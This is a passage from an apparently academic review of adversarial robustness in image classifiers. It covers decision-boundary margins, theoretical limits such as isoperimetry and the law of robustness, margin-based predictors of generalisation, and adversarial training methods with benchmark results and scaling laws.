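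Ford and colleagues compared this formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, because its boundaries were farther away than its error rate in noise implied. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, since it had become more robust to small perturbations but not to noise.

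The agreement can be rough for single images. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1 per cent of noisy copies of one ImageNet panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of about 0.25 from the picture to the poodle boundary, and an attack aimed at the poodle class reached that boundary at 0.19. An attack that allowed any wrong class reached a different boundary at only 0.024.

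For the noisy copies themselves, the relation holds for an error region of any shape, not only one with a flat boundary. The isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions implies that if a network mislabels a share μ of the copies, half of all copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to this limit. To keep half of the copies at least 0.5 away from an error when σ = 0.1, a network could mislabel no more than about three in 10 million. That would be hard to achieve, since a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 still mislabelled 22.5 per cent of test images with the same noise.

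This is the strongest sense in which small margins are unavoidable for networks in use, but it applies to noisy images. The inequality does not limit the margin of the clean photograph, which is at the centre of the noise, about 5.5 from a typical noisy copy when σ = 0.1. The evidence that clean photographs follow the same formula is experimental.

A second set of experiments tests the other half of the claim, that random noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 and succeeded on 94.2 per cent of images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations for each of these images, up to ten times as long as the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.5 per cent of these images.

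On CIFAR-10, the corresponding share in two-class tasks was 41 per cent. If the attack had found the nearest point of a flat boundary, 2,000 random draws of that length would change the label of only about three images in 100,000. Either an attack that typically overshot by a factor of about 1.6 or a boundary that bends towards the image in some directions would explain the difference. Random noise therefore detects nearby boundaries poorly, but not quite as poorly as the flat-boundary formula implies.

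### Are the classes far enough apart?

If photographs of different classes were almost identical, no classifier could have wide margins. Yang and colleagues examined this in 2020 by measuring the distance between the closest two training images with different labels. A classifier could in principle give every training image a margin of half that distance. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, report that half the distance is 1.375 for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ₂ norm, well above both the usual ℓ₂ perturbation budget of 0.5 and the margins that Paiton and colleagues measured in a standard network.

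Kienitz and colleagues argue that this radius is too large, because an image can be far from every image of another class and still be close to a weighted average of several. They therefore measured the distance from each image to the nearest such average of its neighbours in another class, using as many neighbours as the image has pixel values. The table gives their results in the ℓ₂ norm.

| Dataset | Half the distance between the closest images | Smallest distance to a blend |
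|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.788 | 0.255 |

The blends do not lower the radius for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They lower it to just above the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and to about half that budget for SVHN, though another table in the paper gives a higher SVHN figure of 0.525. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows longer perturbations. Changing only 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's values by that amount produces a perturbation of length 0.578, and changing all of them produces one of length 1.74, which exceeds even the original radius.

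The lower figures depend on a few unusual cases. In CIFAR-10, only 132 of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class have a blend closer than 1.375. Most of these blends are blurred pictures with no recognisable object, so it is unclear whether they should count as members of the other class. Both radii also describe a finite set of training images, and a larger set could contain closer pairs. Still, even the most cautious CIFAR-10 figure, the worst case in the whole dataset, is several times larger than the margins of many ordinary images in a standard network.

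Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved a theorem based on the same idea in 2023. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If the sets for different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. Shafahi and colleagues assume the opposite of this concentration, a bounded density, but the low measured dimension of image classes suggests that photographs are closer to the concentrated case.

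Human vision is another reason to doubt that small margins are inevitable. The theorems apply to any classifier, which would include a person sorting pictures. If photographs met the theorems' conditions, people would be vulnerable too, yet people still see the original object in images that fool networks. However, these images do not test a person's worst case, because researchers can follow a network's gradients to the worst perturbation but cannot do the same for a person. Ford and colleagues also note that people classify noisy images better than the networks of the time did, and a lower error rate in noise leaves room for wider margins.

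### Do larger images have smaller margins?

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by showing networks the same pictures at different sizes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to their generators. They shrank the pictures in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences.

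First they checked the assumption behind the theorems. For each class they drew the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all its images. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 pixels. At 32 pixels, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would then guarantee nothing unless a typical pixel value changed by about half its full range. The box sizes are uncertain because most of the images were flipped, cropped or filtered copies of a few hundred originals. But the theorem would not apply even if the boxes were considerably larger.

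The attacks still became easier as the images grew, by the paper's measure. The table shows the mean squared change per value that was enough to make the most robust network misclassify 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The last two columns convert these figures to ℓ₂ lengths.

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | ℓ₂ length, 64 pixels | ℓ₂ length, 400 pixels |
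|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 6 to 23, but the total length of the perturbation rose in all three cases. Whether larger images are more fragile therefore depends on the measure. Change per value better reflects what a person would notice, and by that measure the larger images are more fragile.

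High dimension alone does not make this result unavoidable. Suppose a network first shrinks each image from 256 to 64 pixels wide, by averaging 4×4 blocks of pixels, and then classifies the smaller image. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a perturbation, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value as for the 64-pixel images. The network would lose whatever accuracy the finer detail provides, and the networks in the experiment did tend to be more accurate on larger images. The extra fragility on larger images comes from using that detail, or from how networks use it.

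The experiment also included attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label. On the food pictures, these required 3.6 times the mean squared change of an unrestricted attack at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400 pixels. The ratio also fell for the seeds, but not consistently for the image generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra change vanishes in very high dimensions if every label keeps a fixed share of the cube, but their proof assumes the same bounded density that their own measurements contradict.

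They leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks. A result about untrained networks is evidence that it comes from the networks. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) points out that a ReLU network with random weights gives an input x a score of about ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, while the slope of the score is about 1. The input is therefore roughly √d times closer to the boundary than to the origin before any training.

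When an image grows without becoming brighter, ‖x‖ grows like √d, so the length of this perturbation stays the same. The mean squared change then falls as 1/d, or 39-fold when the image's side grows from 64 to 400 pixels. The measured falls are smaller, which may mean that training removed part of a weakness that the architecture started with. This is only a suggestion, because the networks in the experiment were mostly pretrained on ImageNet and so were far from random weights.

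### The law of robustness

A different kind of theorem relates smoothness to the size of the network. A function's Lipschitz constant L is its steepest slope between any two inputs. If a classifier's score is +1 or −1 on every training input and its boundary is where the score is 0, each input's margin is at least 1/L. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have

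L ≳ √(nd/p)

The argument compares how hard it is for a smooth function to fit noise with how many functions there are to choose from:

1. The inputs must satisfy an isoperimetry condition, which is a form of concentration of measure. For inputs of length about 1, it means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d.
2. Part of each label is noise that the input cannot predict. For any one function chosen in advance, the chance of matching the noise on n examples to a fixed degree is at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
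3. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Fitting n labels generally takes only about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of order 55, and reducing that constant to order 1 would require about 154 million parameters. If the images varied in only 26 directions, as Pope and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimate suggests, the effective d would be 26 and the requirement would fall to about 1.3 million.

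These figures omit the constants, which are large. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the bound with an explicit factor of ε/512, where ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level and is at most 1. With that factor and an isoperimetry constant of 1, the proven bound on L for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. The law is therefore useful for understanding how smoothness scales with data and parameters, but not for estimating the slope of a particular network.

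The theorem's conditions also limit what it implies for image classifiers. The labels must contain real noise, and the network must fit them closely enough to memorise some of that noise. If the image fully determined the label, the theorem would not apply. The isoperimetry condition is less of an obstacle, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other inputs, and the 2026 paper covers several further kinds of data.

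Even where the law holds, a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that margins are small, because the constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and that slope could occur far from every ordinary image. A large number of parameters also does not guarantee a smooth function, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on L and training may end far above it.

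## Do larger margins mean better accuracy on new data?

A standard CIFAR-10 network has tiny margins but still generalises, which means it does well on new data from the same source as the training data. For support vector machines, which choose the flat boundary farthest from the training points, wide margins guarantee good generalisation.

### Why margins matter for flat boundaries

Fitting the correct labels is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new data if it could have fitted any labels at all. Requiring a wide margin limits how many points a flat boundary can separate under every possible labelling. Suppose that n points lie within a distance R of the origin and that, however we label them +1 or −1, some flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels with a margin of at least γ.

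1. For any labels yᵢ, the boundary has a perpendicular w of length 1 with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ γ for every point. Adding these up gives w·Σyᵢxᵢ ≥ nγ, so the vector Σyᵢxᵢ has length at least nγ.
2. If we choose the labels by tossing coins, the points partly cancel, and the average squared length of Σyᵢxᵢ is Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most nR². At least one labelling therefore gives a vector no longer than R√n.
3. For that labelling, nγ ≤ R√n, so n is at most (R/γ)².

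A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 30 from the origin. With a margin of 1, a flat boundary can fit arbitrary labels on at most 900 such images, regardless of the number of input dimensions. If it separates 50,000 of them by that margin, it has almost certainly found a real pattern. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 90,000, which is more than the whole training set, so this argument no longer shows that the boundary has found a real pattern, though it may have.

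### Bounds for deep networks

The first step needs a single direction w that works for every point, and a curved boundary has no such direction. A nearest-neighbour rule, for example, has a margin of at least 1.375 at every CIFAR-10 training image, roughly ten times the typical margin of a standard network, yet it classifies new images poorly. Wide margins on the training set therefore don't guarantee accuracy on new data, so a bound for deep networks must depend on something besides the margin.

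In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used the size of the weights to bound the test error. It is at most the share of training examples whose lead in score falls below some threshold, plus a term that grows with the network's spectral complexity and shrinks as the threshold or the number of examples increases. The main part of the spectral complexity is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the leads and this product, so it doesn't improve the bound. But the product describes the worst case, in which every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Ten layers that can each double a length give a factor of 1,024, even if the network stretches small changes to real images far less.

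Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used the structure of the data instead. Suppose that every training example has a margin above γ, and cut the data manifold into pieces so small that any two points in a piece are within γ of each other. If a piece contains a training image of a cat, the network gives the right label to every other cat in that piece. Mistakes can only happen in pieces where training provided no example of the class, so the bound depends on the number of pieces:

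generalisation gap ≤ √( ln 2 · N · 2ᵏ⁺¹ · (C/γ)ᵏ / m ) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / m )

The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on new data and on the training set. N is the number of classes, k the intrinsic dimension, m the number of training examples, and C a constant that reflects the size and shape of the manifold. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 10 classes, 50,000 examples and data of 20 dimensions, which is within the range of estimates for CIFAR-10, the first term is about 17 even on the generous assumption that the margin is as large as C. An error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require about 1.5 billion examples. So many are needed because the manifold has about a million pieces, or 10 million combinations of piece and class, and 50,000 images leave at least 99.5 per cent of them empty. With 50,000 images, the first term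 falls below 1 only if the data have 11 dimensions or fewer. In the 20-dimensional case, halving the margin would multiply the number of examples needed by about a million.

The bound is attractive in that the network's depth and width do not appear in it. The margin that matters for the bound is the one measured along the manifold, because the argument only requires nearby points on the manifold to share a label. A boundary can therefore pass very close to an image without weakening the bound, as long as it does so off the manifold.

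### Predicting the gap from margins at several layers

A bound can be far too high and still rank networks in the right order, so researchers have also tested whether measured margins predict accuracy. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) trained 100 convolutional networks on a two-class version of CIFAR, varying the size of the starting weights so that the networks ended with different test errors. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins across the training set, and the area under the curve of these margins, sorted by size, predicted how well a network would do relative to the others.

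Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tried to predict the gap itself, using distances at hidden layers as well as at the input:

1. At the input and three hidden layers, estimate each training example's distance to the boundary with the calculation from DeepFool's first step.
2. Divide the distances at each layer by the overall spread of that layer's outputs, so that rescaling the weights cannot inflate them.
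3. Summarise each layer's distances with five numbers, namely the median, the two quartiles and two limits for unusually large and small values.
4. Fit a linear regression from the logarithms of these 20 numbers to the known gaps of a collection of trained networks.

They tested this on 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and on 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100. The regression fitted the gaps closely, with an adjusted R² of 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 respectively. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, and the adjustment allows for the number of inputs. The table gives R² for networks left out of the fit, where a negative value means guessing the average gap would have been more accurate.

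| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances at four layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Distances at the best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Leads divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | – | – |
| Input margins estimated from slopes | negative | negative | negative |

In one comparison of three networks, margins at the hidden layers grew with test accuracy, while margins at the input shrank slightly.

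Some of this success probably comes from how varied the networks were. To get a wide range of gaps, Jiang and colleagues trained some networks on data with 20 per cent wrong labels and others with heavy weight decay. The resulting differences in gap are easier to detect than those between two well-trained networks. The regression also needs a collection of similar networks whose gaps are already known.

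### Later comparisons and a competition

A later large comparison, also led by Jiang, tested many proposed measures of generalisation. Mouton reports that measures combining score leads with the size of the weights, including the one based on spectral complexity, were generally poor predictors.

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition at NeurIPS 2020 set a harder test. It used 550 networks in eight sets, all trained to nearly zero loss (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023, *Input margins can predict generalization too*). Entrants had to rank the networks in each set by their gap, using only the weights and the training data. The organisers scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how much it revealed about which of two networks had the smaller gap. They held pairs of training settings fixed and counted the worst result, so a measure couldn't score well just by detecting one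 setting, such as depth.

The winning entry averaged only 22.9 on the four sets the organisers had kept back. It combined a measure of how tightly the classes cluster in hidden layers with accuracy on blends of training images, and did not use margins. The same team's best margin measure scored 13.9.

Mouton repeated the regression of Jiang and colleagues on the competition's networks, using fewer summary numbers to avoid overfitting. The hidden-layer distances gave an R² above 0.9 for three of the eight sets, between 0.63 and 0.72 for three others, and 0.38 and 0.30 for the last two. So the method partly works on networks that its designers had not chosen, but much less reliably than the original results suggested.

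### Measuring in directions where the data vary

In Mouton's tests, measuring input margins more accurately did not make them better predictors of test accuracy, which rules out inaccurate estimates as the main reason they predict poorly. The quick one-step estimate had an average rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.24. A more careful DeepFool search found closer boundary points but lowered the correlation to 0.19.

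The problem seems to be that the nearest boundary tends to lie in a direction in which the data hardly vary. For example, a network may have a boundary very close to an MNIST digit in the direction of brighter border pixels, but those pixels are always black, so no ordinary test digit will cross it. Mouton measured how much each direction of variation in the data contributed to the shortest perturbations in 12 of the networks. The directions that account for the first 70 per cent of the variance contributed about 1 per cent or less. Those that account for the last 1 per cent of the variance contributed between 40 and 80 per cent, although this is partly because there are so many of them.

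Mouton, Theunissen and Davel therefore restricted the search to the few directions in which the training images vary most, and called the resulting distance the constrained margin. If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along those directions, the first estimate is

(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖

A version of DeepFool then refines it in small steps, always within the chosen directions and the range of values in the data. A standard rule based on how the variance falls off gave only three to eight directions.

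The table shows the rank correlation between a network's average margin on training images and its test accuracy. The correlation is 1 if ranking the networks by margin gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and −1 if it gives the reverse order.

| Networks and data | Ordinary input margin | First hidden layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
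| Network-in-Network, SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Network-in-Network, flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Network-in-Network, pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Network-in-Network, augmented CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
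| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

A measure with a correlation of 0.24 orders about 62 per cent of pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.66 about 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the competition's scale, the constrained margin averaged 27 on the four held-out sets, slightly higher than 22.9 for the winner and 24.2 for the best later method in the comparison.

The improvement depends on both how few directions the search uses and which ones they are. In the two sets that Mouton examined most closely, margins measured along ten randomly chosen directions of variation predicted accuracy much less well than margins measured along the top ten. Adding more directions made the prediction steadily worse, until it was only as good as the ordinary input margin's.

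This fits the bound of Sokolić and colleagues, in which only the margin along the manifold matters. But a flat subspace of three to eight dimensions only crudely approximates a curved manifold of perhaps 20. The boundary points that the search finds are also not realistic photographs. In the CIFAR-10 examples, parts of the picture turn black or change colour, and in a Fashion-MNIST example, the faint outline of a shoe appears on a pair of trousers as the class changes to ankle boot. The constrained margin may therefore mostly measure how well a network tolerates large changes in brightness, colour and overall shape, which is useful but differs from distance along the manifold.

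The method also fails on data that is easy to construct. Suppose two classes sit at +1 and −1 along one direction, and every other direction is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The directions of greatest variance then run parallel to the ideal boundary, so moving along them never reaches it. The ordinary margin is 1, but the constrained margin is enormous and does not measure how well the classes are separated.

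### Where margins mislead

An average margin also depends on the quality of the training data. Mouton trained networks of increasing width on three versions each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. One version was clean, one had wrong labels on 20 per cent of the images for MNIST and 10 per cent for CIFAR-10, and one had the same shares of images replaced by random noise. When only the width changed, wider networks had both larger average input margins and lower validation error.

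Within each network, both the mislabelled images and the noise images had smaller average margins than the clean ones. For mislabelled images this is partly unavoidable, because a boundary has to pass between a mislabelled 3 and the ordinary 3s around it. These boundaries also reduced the margins of clean images, and accuracy fell. The noise images in MNIST were at least 10 away from any image with a different label, so their margins could have been much wider. Mouton suggests that once a network has memorised such an image, nothing in training pushes the boundary farther away. The noise hardly affected accuracy on MNIST, but its small margins lowered the average, so anyone judging by the average margin would wrongly expect the network to generalise worse.

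Changes in the networks can also make the margin's ranking less accurate. The two CINIC-10 sets in the table are nearly identical apart from batch normalisation, but the correlation for the constrained margin is 0.67 with it and 0.23 without it. Among networks that differ only in weight decay, the constrained margin ranked the flowers networks perfectly, but its ranking of the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalisation had a slight negative correlation with the correct order. The relationship between constrained margin and accuracy also differs between VGG networks with two convolutional layers and those with six, so networks with the same margin can have different accuracies.

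The best layer for measuring hidden-layer distances varies between sets of networks. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the last layer gave a correlation of 0.83 and the first 0.58. For the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalisation, the last layer gave 0.11 and the first 0.80. Without test data, there is no known way to tell which layer will work. The competition's networks are also small, with at most about a dozen convolutional layers, so success on them is weak evidence about much larger models.

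Studies of larger networks have found conflicting relationships between ordinary input margins and accuracy. Mouton cites one study of 18 ImageNet networks in which the more accurate ones were easier to attack, and another of eight in which they were harder to attack. Both findings are correlations across networks that differ in many other ways.

Training networks to have wider margins is a more direct test. Elsayed and colleagues did this in 2018 by penalizing training examples that lay too close to the boundary, measuring the distance both at the input and in hidden layers. According to Mouton, the margins grew, and accuracy improved when some training labels were wrong, but test accuracy did not improve significantly with ordinary labels.

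## How far can training widen margins, and at what cost?

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that ordinary training raises the smallest margin but greatly reduces the average one. Mickisch and colleagues also measured shrinking average margins. The usual remedy is adversarial training.

### One update at a time

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss within a perturbation budget ε, averaged over the training images:

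minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the list of weights, L is the loss and y is the correct label. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a deep network, so each update approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the following procedure on CIFAR-10:

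1. Add a small random perturbation to the image.
2. Take ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of which moves every value by 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change.
3. Hold the perturbation fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

With the attack, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The attack may also miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

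The linear case shows which features adversarial training discourages. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose feature i averages +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. A weight wᵢ of the right sign adds |wᵢ|μᵢ to the average lead, but the attack subtracts |wᵢ|ε, so the weight raises the average worst-case lead only if μᵢ is larger than ε. Adversarial training therefore tends to discard features whose μᵢ is below ε, even if many of them together would identify the class almost perfectly.

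### Variants of adversarial training

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability. An attack can succeed because the network already misclassifies the image, or because it classifies the image correctly but has a boundary within the budget. TRADES has one term for each:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of the difference between the predictions on x and x + δ

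The second term measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities and does not use the correct label. A larger β gives more weight to stability. On RobustBench, TRADES has an accuracy of 84.92 per cent and a robust accuracy of 53.08 per cent. An earlier network of the same architecture, trained with plain adversarial training, has an accuracy of 87.14 per cent and a robust accuracy of 44.04 per cent.

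Putting more weight on stability does not always make a network more robust. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β, the weight on stability, from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy fell steadily from 95.21 to 93.07 per cent, while robust accuracy barely changed, peaking at 71.31 per cent when β was 3 and ending at 70.69 per cent.

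MMA training (for max-margin adversarial), published by Ding and colleagues in 2020, replaces the fixed budget with a separate one for each image. It finds the shortest perturbation δ* that takes a correctly classified image to the boundary, and lowers the loss there. If F is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, the ℓ₂ margin changes with the weights as follows:

∂(margin)/∂θ = ∂F/∂θ ÷ ‖∇ₓF‖, with both gradients taken at x + δ*

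Raising the lead at the current boundary point therefore pushes the boundary away from the image. Training stops doing this once the margin reaches a chosen maximum, and uses the ordinary loss for images that the network still misclassifies. The method's RobustBench entry has a robust accuracy of 41.44 per cent, slightly below the 44.04 per cent of plain adversarial training with a larger network. This comparison does not show that separate budgets help at 8/255, but it is inconclusive because the networks differ in size.

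Curvature regularisation imitates part of adversarial training without a full attack. Adversarial training makes the loss less curved around each image, as well as flattening the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018 to penalise the curvature of the loss directly, by comparing its gradient at the image with its gradient a short distance away in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

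penalty = ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is that direction and h is the distance. A ResNet-18 trained with this penalty has a robust accuracy of 38.50 per cent on RobustBench, so the penalty alone provides considerable robustness, but a later adversarially trained ResNet-18 reaches 51.06 per cent.

### Margins that are wider than necessary

Adversarial training can push the decision boundary farther from the data than the perturbation budget requires. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2021 that this happens along the directions of adversarial perturbations, and that the excess margin reduces accuracy. If those directions contain predictive features, a network that becomes insensitive to changes along them well beyond the budget loses information about the class.

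Their method adds helper examples to training. If δ is the adversarial perturbation for an image, the helper is the image plus 2δ, labeled with the class an ordinary network assigns to the image plus δ. This encourages the boundary to lie between those two perturbed images rather than farther from the original.

RobustBench allows a fairly close comparison between the helper method and another training recipe that used the same architecture and number of generated images. Ordinary accuracy was 86.86 per cent with the helper method and 83.53 per cent with the other recipe, while robust accuracy was nearly equal, at 57.09 and 56.66 per cent. With a larger network, the gain in ordinary accuracy was only 0.83 percentage points. The recipes may differ in other ways, so the helpers may not account for the whole gain.

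*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins along adversarial directions and attributes part of the loss of accuracy to them. Its method accounts for the characteristics of each training example and uses a second network as a teacher to keep the margins moderate.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

According to RobustBench, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44.04 per cent in 2018 to 73.71 per cent in 2024. Much of the gain came with more training images. The models in the table all use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, but training methods also improved over these years.

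| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated, with a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 2023 images came from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Image quality seems to matter as well as quantity, since a model trained with 50 million images from the better generator had higher robust accuracy than one trained with 100 million from the earlier generator.

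Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and a larger network to reach a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent. This was still the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 95.76 per cent for a large vision transformer. They used AutoAttack, as RobustBench does, but their network was not on the leaderboard.

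On ImageNet, the largest gain in robust accuracy came from training on web photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about 1.3 billion captioned images. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 71.0 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for the best earlier model, and its ordinary accuracy was 83.9 per cent. To limit the computation, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then full-sized images and stronger attacks for a short final stage.

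Smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues show that larger networks need more data. When the team trained on ImageNet alone, replacing a large transformer with a huge one raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks only from 54.7 to 54.9 per cent. On a dataset ten times the size, with longer training, the same change raised it from 58.3 to 60.5 per cent. They saw no sign of saturation in their largest runs.

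### Why robust learning needs more data

A simple calculation shows why a dataset can be large enough for accuracy but too small for robustness. Suppose each example has 3,072 values, each with a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier's weights are the average of the training examples after each is multiplied by its label.

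With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the classifier still labels about 98 per cent of new inputs correctly because the errors largely cancel when it adds up thousands of values. If an attack can shift every value by 0.5, robust accuracy is only about 1 per cent. The attack subtracts 0.5 × Σ|wᵢ| from the lead, and in this sum the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling. Robust accuracy rises to about 93 per cent with ten training examples and practically 100 per cent with 100.

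Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple model of the data, one training example can be enough for accuracy, while robustness requires a number that grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions, whatever the learning algorithm.

Wu and colleagues found a similar need for more data on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer trained adversarially on only the original photographs had an ordinary accuracy of 77.16 per cent and a robust accuracy of 56.85 per cent under projected gradient descent. When nine-tenths of the training images were generated, these accuracies rose to 94.40 and 73.77 per cent. Transformers generally need more data than convolutional networks, so the gain may be smaller for other architectures.

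Adversarially trained networks can also suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls if training continues for too long. Ordinary accuracy may not reveal this decline. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that the cause is unclear. Some researchers blame memorisation of training images with a large loss, while others blame images with a small loss and the widening gap between the two kinds. The linear example suggests why memorisation could harm robustness more than accuracy, since small errors in the weights cancel on ordinary inputs but an attack can exploit all of them at once.

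The standard remedies are to stop training early, average predictions over the course of training, or perturb the weights during training. Hameed and Buesser note that these reduce ordinary accuracy more than standard adversarial training does, and report that helper examples recover some of the lost accuracy without harming robustness. More data may also help. Wu and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images without early stopping, and their longest runs gave their highest robust accuracy.

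### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much further larger networks and datasets could raise robust accuracy. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted the loss under attack to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. The loss approaches E as both numbers grow. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

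The fit was useful at the scale where it could be tested. It indicated that the previous best network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 71.59 per cent.

The long-range prediction is less certain. Even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation, the fitted law levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Approaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the study's best network used. This would take an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

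To test whether people do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the best network. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46 per cent. Some perturbed images no longer showed a recognisable object, or clearly showed the wrong one. The team judged 727 images invalid for such reasons. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people was 96.46 per cent.

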